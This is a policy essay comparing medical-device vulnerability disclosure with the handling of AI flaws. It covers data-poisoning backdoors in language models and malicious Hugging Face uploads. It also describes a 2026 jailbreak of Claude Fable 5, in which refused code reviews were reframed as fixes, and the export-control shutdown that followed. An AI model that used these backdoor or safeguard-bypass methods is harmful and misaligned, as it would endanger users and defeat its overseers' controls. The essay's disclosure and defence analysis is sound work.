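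The largest of the three, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7 percent of test requests. The figures for the smaller models were 51.9 and 13.1 percent. The trigger in these tests was ordinary text that might appear naturally on the victim's computer. When the trigger was instead a rare string of characters that the attacker had to plant, the largest model's figure was 10.5 percent. The poisoned models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and they scored about as well as clean models on capability tests.

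This is the most worrying result of the group, but the attack used about 100 million tokens of poison, some 240 times as much as in the earlier study, so it does not show that 250 documents are enough to take over a computer. The attack still worked occasionally with about 500,000 tokens, so the gap may narrow. Hu and colleagues also published their code, which Souly and colleagues had declined to do. Publishing helps other researchers check the work, but code for an attack that takes over computers deserves more caution than code for one that produces gibberish.

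Poison can also do harm without a trigger. In *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, Alber and colleagues reported a simulated attack on the Pile, a popular training dataset. According to NYU Langone, the hospital where members of the team work, replacing 0.001 percent of the data with medical misinformation significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, but standard medical benchmarks did not detect the poisoned models. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* puts the increase in harmful answers at 4.8 percent.

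### Real incidents in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 were described as poisoning, but none was a confirmed case of planted training data creating a backdoor in a widely used model.

In January, a campaign called Poison Fountain asked website owners to hide links to faulty code for AI companies' web crawlers to collect. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, noted that developers might be able to filter the material out. Announcing the campaign probably helped them know what to look for.

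AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes online groups that plant false stories for AI systems to repeat. DuckDuckGo's AI search summary once repeated their claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies. But a search tool can read a web page when someone asks a question, so the mistake doesn't show that anyone poisoned a model's training data.

In November, a security project called malspark scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times. Two contained a hidden Windows program that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The other three had altered instructions that could make a coding agent download and run an attacker's script. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports that all five were still online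 on November 27, the day malspark published its findings. Faisal's *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled them by the next day, but a copy remained on another site.

In a separate case that week, Hugging Face removed 13 collections from an account that had uploaded password-stealing files disguised as models. It acted the day the files appeared, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026).

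Both cases are useful guides to reporting a malicious model, although neither involved poisoned training data. The uploader is the attacker, so there is no honest vendor to protect with an embargo, and more people download the model each day it goes undisclosed. The finder should tell the hosting site and publish the model's name almost immediately. The site should also contact anyone it knows has downloaded the model, since disabling its page doesn't remove existing copies.

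A scan can detect a program hidden in a model file, but a backdoor learned in training would be harder to find because it consists only of slightly different parameters. It can also be cheap to make. TechNews reported in *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) that Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, had poisoned an open-weight model in an hour for less than $100. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that attackers could use poisoned datasets and poisoned models to hijack coding agents.

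### Reporting poisoned pages in a shared dataset

Suppose a researcher finds 300 comments from gardening sites in a public collection of web text. Each contains the same odd phrase, followed by a false claim that a certain weedkiller is safe for dogs. At least three AI developers have trained models on the collection.

No single organization is the vendor. The gardening sites can delete the comments, and the dataset's maintainer can drop the pages from its next release, but only the developers can repair their models. The researcher should first save dated copies of the pages in case someone deletes them, then report to the maintainer, the three developers and a coordinator, all on the same day. Piao and colleagues found that most model developers have a reporting channel. The maintainer, however, may be a small university team with no security staff, so it would need the coordinator's help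 most.

Tracing the dataset's other users is harder. Carlini and colleagues monitored downloads and saw internet addresses, not company names. They also found that people rarely downloaded the biggest datasets whole and mostly used smaller collections built from them. A developer could therefore have the 300 comments without having used the original dataset, just as some device makers had vulnerable network code from suppliers they had never dealt with. The maintainer should post a public notice that names the dataset and the affected versions and asks users to get in touch. Asking for an email address at each download would make future warnings easier to deliver.

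To confirm harm, each developer has to find out whether the comments got through its filters and, if so, whether its model learned from them. Comparing the model's answers with and without the odd phrase is much easier than investigating a model that misbehaves for no obvious reason, because the researcher already knows the likely trigger. Alber's and Hu's results suggest that standard benchmarks would be little help.

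An outsider without access to the developers' models could train a small model on the dataset, but the result might mislead. Hu's backdoor worked far better in larger models, so a small one might look safe when a large one wasn't. Graf's team found the opposite for a milder poison that biased models toward one company over another. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40 percent of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15 percent. Only a test on the developer's own model can show how the poison affects it.

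Removing the comments from future training data takes almost no effort, so developers needn't wait for that test to do it. Automatic cleaning is less dependable. Some developers have an AI rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of planted false claims, so the weedkiller story could easily remain in the data.

Repairing an existing model costs more. Further training is fairly cheap but unreliable. In Hu's largest model, the backdoor worked 92.0 percent of the time after the first stage of clean training and 92.7 percent after the last. That training was not designed to remove the backdoor, and a developer that knows the trigger could train the model to ignore it. But the model might still respond to a similar phrase that nobody had tested.

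Retraining from scratch without the poisoned pages is the surest fix, but the computing it requires rises steeply with model size. This computing is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Souly and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter, so their largest model, which had about 22 times as many parameters as their smallest, also had about 22 times as much training text. It therefore took about 470 times as much computing to train, but the same 250 documents poisoned both models.

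In the meantime, the developer can use a compensating control, such as blocking the unusual trigger phrase or checking answers about weedkiller against a trusted reference. Alber's team built a checker of this kind for medical answers that caught 91.9 percent of the harmful ones, though about a fifth of its alarms were false. Blocking a phrase would not work if the trigger were ordinary text, as in Hu's main experiment. It would be safer to stop an agent from running downloaded programs without permission.

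The researcher also has to decide when to publish the list of pages. The list reveals the trigger, which anyone could then use against a model that had learned it. Publishing only hashes of the pages wouldn't hide the trigger, because anyone can download the dataset and work out which pages match. The public notice could at first give only the dataset's name and the affected versions, while the coordinator gives the list to users who can show that they trained on the dataset. The researcher could publish the list once the known developers have tested and protected their models.

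### A list of ingredients for models

US law now requires makers of connected medical devices to supply a software bill of materials, which lists a device's software components. Such a list could have saved much searching after URGENT/11.

People would learn much less from a similar list of dataset names. Common Crawl supplies 97 percent of the documents in Dolma 3, a large public training dataset, and all of the documents in two others, according to Graf and colleagues. So learning that a model's training data included Common Crawl would hardly narrow the search. A useful list would need more detail for each version of a model.

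| Entry | What it would help people find out |
|---|---|
| Name, version and download date of each dataset | Whether the developer used a poisoned release |
| Address and hash of each page or file | Whether particular poisoned pages were included |
| Filters and automatic rewriting | Whether the poison is likely to have got through |
| Stage of training | Whether the data taught general knowledge or how to handle requests |
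| Any earlier model it was built from, and who changed it | Whether it could have inherited a backdoor |
| Contractors or AI models that produced data | Whether other data from a bad source was used |

*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI used in hospitals. Developers would document where training data came from, how they selected it and which filters they applied, much as drug makers have to disclose the origin of their ingredients. A hospital's security staff would check this record before the model went into use. Models whose training outsiders couldn't audit would get extra scrutiny. The paper reports no trial of the proposal, but hospitals can demand such records as a condition of purchase, which individual chatbot users can't do.

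Developers have several reasons to object to publishing a full list. Their choice of data and filters is a trade secret, and some of the data may be private or covered by contracts. A list could also become evidence in the copyright lawsuits many of them face. Finally, it could help attackers. The attack using expired web addresses depended on public lists of those addresses, and Graf and colleagues assumed that an attacker could test planted text against publicly available filters.

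The security and privacy objections are good reasons not to publish every page address. The copyright objection is weaker, because a company's wish to avoid lawsuits is no reason to leave its customers uninformed about poisoned data. None of these objections justifies keeping no list. Each developer could keep a private, searchable index and answer questions from a coordinator. In the weedkiller case, the coordinator would send each developer the 300 comments and ask which of its models were trained on them. The search should match text as well as hashes, since even a small formatting change alters a hash. The coordinator would still have to trust the answers unless an auditor could check a sample of them.

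### When there is no patch

Early warning is the medical device practice that transfers best. The FDA warned people about SweynTooth before everyone had finished checking whether they were affected. The maintainer of a poisoned dataset could do the same within days, since people will keep downloading it until they hear of the problem. Compensating controls also transfer, provided the developer knows the trigger.

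Deadlines are less suitable for data poisoning because they assume that the vendor can finish a repair. A developer can filter a dataset in a day and test a model in a few weeks, but retraining a large model may take months, and the developer might reasonably decide that a minor backdoor doesn't justify the expense. The deadline should therefore apply to testing the model and publicly announcing a decision about what to do next. If there is no repaired version to install, the advisory should report that the model still has the backdoor, what the developer has blocked, and which uses are unsafe.

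For handling a serious backdoor, Medtronic's recall of its old insulin pumps is a better precedent than the patching of a device. A developer could withdraw the model and return its users to an earlier one, after checking that the earlier model was not trained on the same poisoned pages. The download dates in the developer's list of training data would show where to start checking.

The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw its own copy but not copies that others have downloaded. Other people may have built new models from it, and Goh and colleagues warn that standard safety training may not remove an inherited backdoor. Once a clean replacement is available, the developer should publish the trigger. Attackers could read it too, but businesses running these derived models have no other practical way to check whether their models respond to it.

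## Regulators' powers and developers' legal duties

When a device manufacturer handles a dangerous flaw badly, the FDA can demand a report, refuse an application or order a recall. AI developers in the United States have far fewer written duties. But in June 2026 the government used export law to force a leading model offline within hours of a jailbreak report.

### The FDA's 30-day and 60-day exchange

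When a manufacturer corrects or removes a device to reduce a risk to health, it normally has to report this to the FDA under a regulation called part 806. Having to report every security patch might well lead companies to patch less often. The FDA's nonbinding guidance *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016) explains when the agency expects a report and when it will not insist on one.

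The manufacturer first judges how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how badly a patient could be hurt, from inconvenience to death. Even in doubtful cases, it then has to classify the risk as either "controlled", meaning the remaining chance of harm to patients is acceptably low, or "uncontrolled", meaning it is not. In making this decision, the manufacturer takes into account any compensating controls already in place.

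Two of the FDA's examples involve an open communication port that the device doesn't use. In one, the device's design stops anyone from loading software through the port remotely, so the risk is controlled and the manufacturer can close the port in a routine update without a part 806 report. In the other, nothing stops an attacker from loading software that could make the device unsafe. That risk is uncontrolled, and the manufacturer must report it. But the FDA does not intend to enforce this duty if the manufacturer meets four conditions.

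| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| No known harm | Nobody knows of a death or serious adverse event associated with the flaw |
| Warning within 30 days of learning of the flaw | The manufacturer tells customers and users, identifies interim compensating controls, and makes a repair plan with documented reasons for its timeline |
| Fix within 60 days of learning of the flaw | The manufacturer repairs the flaw, checks that the repair works, distributes it, and follows up with users afterwards as needed |
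| Information sharing | The manufacturer actively participates in an information sharing and analysis organization (ISAO) that covers medical devices, and gives it the customer warnings |

The warning must describe the flaw and its likely impact, list any compensating controls, and tell customers that the company is working to reduce the risk as quickly as it can. It must also either say that the company will tell customers about a fix or offer extra layers of protection. Neither the interim controls nor the fix should create more risk than the original flaw. A compensating control can be the permanent solution if it makes the risk acceptable.

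To count as an active participant, the manufacturer must belong to an ISAO, share vulnerability information with it, and have a documented process for acting on what it learns there. The ISAO must have written policies on member agreements, business and operating procedures, and privacy.

The exemption covers only part 806. A death or serious injury still requires a separate report, and manufacturers of the highest-risk devices still have to describe the change in their annual reports. In another of the FDA's examples, the manufacturer of an implant patches a dangerous built-in password within 60 days but has to report it anyway, because the company isn't active in an ISAO.

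The 30- and 60-day limits are therefore conditions for being excused from filing the report, not general deadlines. A manufacturer that misses them has to file the report and still repair the device as quickly as possible, and the FDA can take enforcement action if it doesn't. In 2016, Animas wrote to patients about its insulin pump 165 days after receiving the vulnerability details. Under the final guidance, published that December, it would have missed the 30-day limit by four and a half months.

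This exchange is sensible because patients gain more from an early warning than from a form sent to the FDA. But the manufacturer classifies its own flaw, so one that wrongly calls a risk "controlled" avoids the report and both time limits. St. Jude had rated several risks acceptable when its own consultants thought otherwise.

The time limits would suit many AI flaws if a compensating control could count as the fix for a poisoned model that takes longer to retrain. But regulators have nothing to offer AI developers in return for meeting them, because developers mostly have no duty to report a harmless flaw.

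### Section 524B and the Illumina settlement

Congress made some of the FDA's advice compulsory in December 2022, when it added section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to a "cyber device", which contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Under the U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, a company that applies to sell one has to do three main things:

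- submit a plan to find and address flaws "in a reasonable time" after the device goes on sale, including through coordinated disclosure
- design and maintain the device securely, and provide patches on a regular schedule for known unacceptable flaws and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks
- supply a software bill of materials that lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components

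The FDA can refuse to accept an application that lacks this information, according to Blue Goat Cyber, a security consultancy. Section 524B doesn't mention refusal, but the FDA announced in March 2023 that it would generally refuse incomplete applications starting that October. A refusal could be worse for a manufacturer than a fine, because the manufacturer can't sell the device until the FDA has reviewed it. The agency's current guidance on these applications dates from February 3, 2026. According to Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), the agency's guidance treats security as part of a company's whole quality system, from design and purchasing to what happens after a sale.

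The law's main limit is that its duties begin only when a manufacturer submits an application. The manufacturer of a hospital's old pump doesn't have to provide a component list unless it applies for approval of a change, although the FDA keeps its other powers over older devices. The law also doesn't specify how many days a manufacturer has to release a patch. It could already cover some AI flaws, since a connected medical device containing a language model would probably count as a cyber device.

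The government can also punish a company for misleading it about security. In July 2025 Illumina, which makes DNA sequencing machines, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle a case under the False Claims Act, a law against cheating the government. The Justice Department alleged that between 2016 and 2023 Illumina sold federal agencies machines with security vulnerabilities while falsely claiming that their software met recognized security standards. A former Illumina manager brought the case as a whistleblower and received $1.9 million. The settlement did not establish that Illumina was liable.

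The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken into a machine. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer that sold a model to a federal agency and knowingly exaggerated its resistance to jailbreaks. But the law covers only claims for government money, so it wouldn't help a private customer who was misled in the same way.

### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

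On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Because of this ability, the public version, Claude Fable 5, had much stronger safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organizations for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, soon found a way past some of those safeguards. They gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then turned its output into scripts that tested the fixes, which took several steps by hand. A model has to find a flaw to fix it, so an attacker could learn from the same answers. In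 one case Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told the government about this on Thursday, June 11, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Officials asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's safeguards, according to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026). It is unclear who started the testing. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that an unnamed source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.

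The times below come from Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11, evening | Amazon shares its findings with officials |
| June 12, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, by their account |
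| June 12, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, by the company's account |
| June 12, 5:21 p.m. | The Commerce Department's order arrives |
| June 12, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |
| June 26 | Commerce allows a list of approved organizations to use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the controls on both models |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

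The order was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a specific company needs a license for a specific export. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to either model without a license, even inside the United States. News Times (2026), citing a copy seen by Bloomberg, reported that the letter threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic's foreign employees lost access, and because the company couldn't immediately check nationalities, everyone else did too. This was the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

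### The case for the order and the case against it

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government acted reluctantly after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness" and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access. CyberScoop reported that officials also reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

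Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department bureau responsible for export controls, later denied that the order was a reaction to Jassy. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told a House committee in July (quoted in S&P Global, 2026). He said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model.

Anthropic answered that it had received only spoken evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which had turned up a few minor, known flaws. No tester had found a universal jailbreak. The company warned that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers, because every model has jailbreaks of this kind. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open legal process based on technical facts.

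Anthropic later published tests to support this. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could identify the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the one exploit demonstration, including the small and inexpensive Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce it.

Anthropic privately asked Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's paper. She helped write the international standards for vulnerability disclosure and advises the Commerce Department on technology, and she believed she was the only outside expert to have read the paper. She concluded that Amazon's requests were defensive and that programmers need a model to answer such requests. She wrote that the behavior "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying to fix it would only make the model worse for defenders. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order, though most of them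 had not seen the paper.

The government's best argument is that officials could not know how much further the method of bypassing the safeguards would go, whatever Amazon's researchers had already got out of the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so only safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous for general release, and someone had got past part of them in two days. Anthropic's tests don't fully answer this argument, because they show that the reported results were ordinary, not that the method could never produce anything worse.

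That was a reason to investigate urgently, but the evidence for a shutdown was weak. If officials had tried Amazon's prompts on a few public models that Friday, they would have learned that the reported results gave attackers little they didn't already have. Semafor reported that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had used the jailbreak, which would have been a much better reason to act. However, Semafor could not establish the basis for that suspicion, and an Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised Chinese access with the company.

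The order's legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user who prompts a hosted model receives only an answer, not the model's parameters or code. The Commerce Department has generally treated cloud computing as a service that its export rules don't cover. The government could argue that someone might copy a model's abilities by collecting enough answers, but the rules don't usually treat that possibility alone as an export. A legal technology company challenged the order in court on June 23, a week before Commerce lifted it.

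### What the new classifier fixed

Anthropic settled the matter partly by training a new safety classifier to block Amazon's technique, a step Moussouris thought futile. The classifier blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. According to Anthropic, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, examined both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

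The new classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic published the 99 percent figure but no figure for these false positives, so outsiders can't tell whether the tradeoff was worthwhile. Moussouris was right that blocking the technique would hurt defenders, though she was wrong if she meant that nobody could block it.

The security benefit also seems small. When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models Anthropic had just shown could find the same flaws. The fix therefore helps mainly if someone could have developed Amazon's method into a way to reach abilities that only Fable 5 has.

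Anthropic describes its classifiers as having a safety margin, meaning that they block some requests that are probably harmless as a precaution. It argues that Amazon's technique got requests in this margin past the classifiers, but not the dangerous requests they are meant to stop. This resembles the FDA's distinction between controlled and uncontrolled risk. By that standard, Anthropic would have called the flaw controlled, as St. Jude did with some of its own flaws, and a regulator would have been right to check that claim. CAISI was well placed to check it before the order.

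### How the FDA acts on a dangerous device

The FDA publishes the reasons for its actions. Its Symbiq notice named the pump, the danger and the interim precautions, and its 2017 warning letter to Abbott lists the company's failures in enough detail for others to learn from them. The order against Anthropic was secret until Bloomberg published it four days later, and it contained no technical finding. Officials could have described how severe the jailbreak was without publishing the method.

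The FDA also has staff who understand the products it regulates, and it works with a security coordinator. They took more than four months to confirm the St. Jude flaws, which would be far too slow for a jailbreak that anyone can copy. The government had suitable experts at CAISI and the NSA, but it decided within about a day of Amazon's call. Kessler told Congress that other departments had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require such a review.

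The two fields also differ in how many steps regulators can take before a product is taken off the market. The FDA can ask a manufacturer to warn users, recommend a compensating control, send a warning letter or seek a voluntary recall. If there is a reasonable probability that a device will cause serious harm or death, section 518(e) of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets the agency order the manufacturer to stop distributing it immediately. The manufacturer can then get a hearing within 10 days, before the FDA decides whether to order a recall.

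That would be a good model for AI because it lets the government act first in an emergency and hear the company soon afterwards. Fable 5 was offline for more than 10 days, and Anthropic had to negotiate its return. The Commerce Department could also have taken a smaller step. Fable 5 already passed some security requests to Opus 4.8, so officials could have asked Anthropic to send all of them there while both sides tested the jailbreak. Everyone else could have kept using Fable 5.

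Withdrawing a medical device can kill patients who depend on it, so the FDA usually tells them to keep using their devices. Few people depend on a single AI model to stay alive, and Anthropic's other models remained available. Still, businesses that had built Fable 5 into their software had to switch without warning, and Nolan reports that a British member of Parliament said hospitals and researchers had been using it. Turning off a hosted model is also easier than recalling a pump, and turning it back on is just as easy. This makes a shutdown useful in an emergency, but it also tempts officials to order one before checking the evidence.

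The terms of the model's return were no clearer than the order. In his letter of June 30, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and address security risks, work with the government on release standards, and report malicious activity. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that Commerce kept the right to restore the controls but set no criteria for doing so and offered no notice, hearing or appeal.

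### Whether people will report the next jailbreak

The 2016 guidance reduces the consequences a manufacturer faces for admitting a flaw. The Fable 5 order did the reverse, and the following month Pliny the Liberator withheld a jailbreak for fear that releasing it would lead to more bans. That is only one case, and Anthropic opened a public program for cyber jailbreaks soon after the order, so the overall effect on reporting is unknown.

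Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could also discourage AI companies from being open with the government about their models. A developer that expects a shutdown has a reason to require outside testers to sign nondisclosure agreements, which would make it harder for anyone else to learn of a flaw.

The order could also encourage self-interested reports, because a company that can get a competitor's product suspended with an alarming phone call has a motive much like a short seller's. According to Axios, at least five companies besides Amazon contacted officials about Fable 5 before the shutdown. There is no evidence that any of them acted in bad faith, and going to the government is a legitimate form of disclosure. The best defense against self-interested reports is a quick, neutral test of the claim before officials act.

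An unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as a reviewer may have inflamed the dispute because the administration saw her as a "radical Democrat", according to Jeremy Kahn's Fortune article *‘Fix this code’* (2026). If so, officials were judging a technical review by its author's supposed politics. Neutral experts are scarce, and fewer will agree to check a disputed jailbreak if doing so could make them a target.

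Export law has interfered with disclosure before. Moussouris recalls that in 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among more than 40 countries, added "intrusion software" to its list. The broad wording also covered researchers who sent details of a flaw to a vendor abroad. She and other experts spent years negotiating exemptions for this work. Any future controls on AI models should exempt jailbreak reports from the start.

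The government could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing how severe a vulnerability must be before it will consider suspending a model, and by promising to let the developer try a fix first unless attackers are already causing serious harm. Researchers could then report minor vulnerabilities without fearing that the model would be suspended.

### What the law makes AI developers report

Most current AI laws require a report after serious harm, whereas the FDA's rules can require one for a flaw that has hurt nobody.

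The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

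Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident involve actual harm: harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death from loss of control of a model, and injury or death from theft of or tampering with a model's parameters. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a tester got working instructions for a nerve agent from a model and nobody used them, the developer would therefore have nothing to report. Developers also don't have to report data poisoning that has caused no harm, unless the backdoor makes the model deceive its developer in the way the law describes.

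New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have covered critical failures of technical controls that gave clear evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A severe universal jailbreak might have qualified. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's, so a harmless jailbreak probably won't have to be reported.

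Illinois's SB 315 is similar and takes effect at the same time. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor might ask how a developer handled jailbreak reports that it never had to send to the state.

The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which generally means the most powerful ones. These providers must test their models against attack, reduce serious risks, protect the models from intruders and report serious incidents without undue delay. A serious incident is one that has led to harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

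A jailbreak or backdoor that has caused no harm doesn't meet that definition, but the regulator could still learn of it another way. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why each model's risks are acceptable, and to update it if they have reason to think the justification no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for biological weapons could well give them such a reason if their justification relied on the model's safeguards. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since August 2026, and it can ask a provider to restrict or recall a model.

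The US government's new clearinghouse is for flaws in ordinary software rather than in AI models. It is meant to coordinate the search for these flaws, confirm them, and help distribute patches. Participation is voluntary. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA and other officials. The order bars using its section on frontier models to create a mandatory license for releasing them. Ten days later, Commerce required Anthropic to get such a license under a different law.

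The White House launched the clearinghouse on July 14 under the name Gold Eagle. Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says the announcement left basic questions open, including who takes part, how long findings stay secret, and whether a software company may warn its own customers about a flaw found through the program. Gold Eagle may be a good place to report a flaw that an AI model finds in a hospital's software, but nothing in the order requires anyone to report a jailbreak or a poisoned dataset there.

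| Rule | Must a developer report a jailbreak that has harmed nobody? | Must it report data poisoning that has harmed nobody? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Only if the model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not | Probably not, with a similar exception |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Probably not, though an auditor may ask about it | Probably not, though an auditor may ask about it |
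| EU AI Act | Not as an incident, but signatories to the code may have to update their risk report | The same |
| US clearinghouse | No | No |

Anthropic has gone further than these rules require. To get Fable 5 back after the jailbreak that caused the dispute, it promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share its new safeguards for testing. Its competitors have no such duty under the June agreement, so Anthropic may now have to disclose more than a competitor with weaker safeguards.

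A general duty would be fairer, but it would need a high threshold. If developers had to report every jailbreak, officials would receive thousands of reports of trivial ones. The FDA avoids this problem with medical devices by asking for reports only of uncontrolled risks. The law could require developers to report any jailbreak above a set level on a shared severity scale such as CJS, whether or not it had harmed anyone. Poisoning would need its own threshold.

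Lawmakers could then excuse a developer from the formal report, much as the FDA does for device manufacturers, if the developer quickly warned other affected developers, blocked the method and passed an independent retest, and nobody had been hurt. The time limits for jailbreaks should be much shorter than the FDA's 30 and 60 days, and someone other than the developer should confirm the severity rating.
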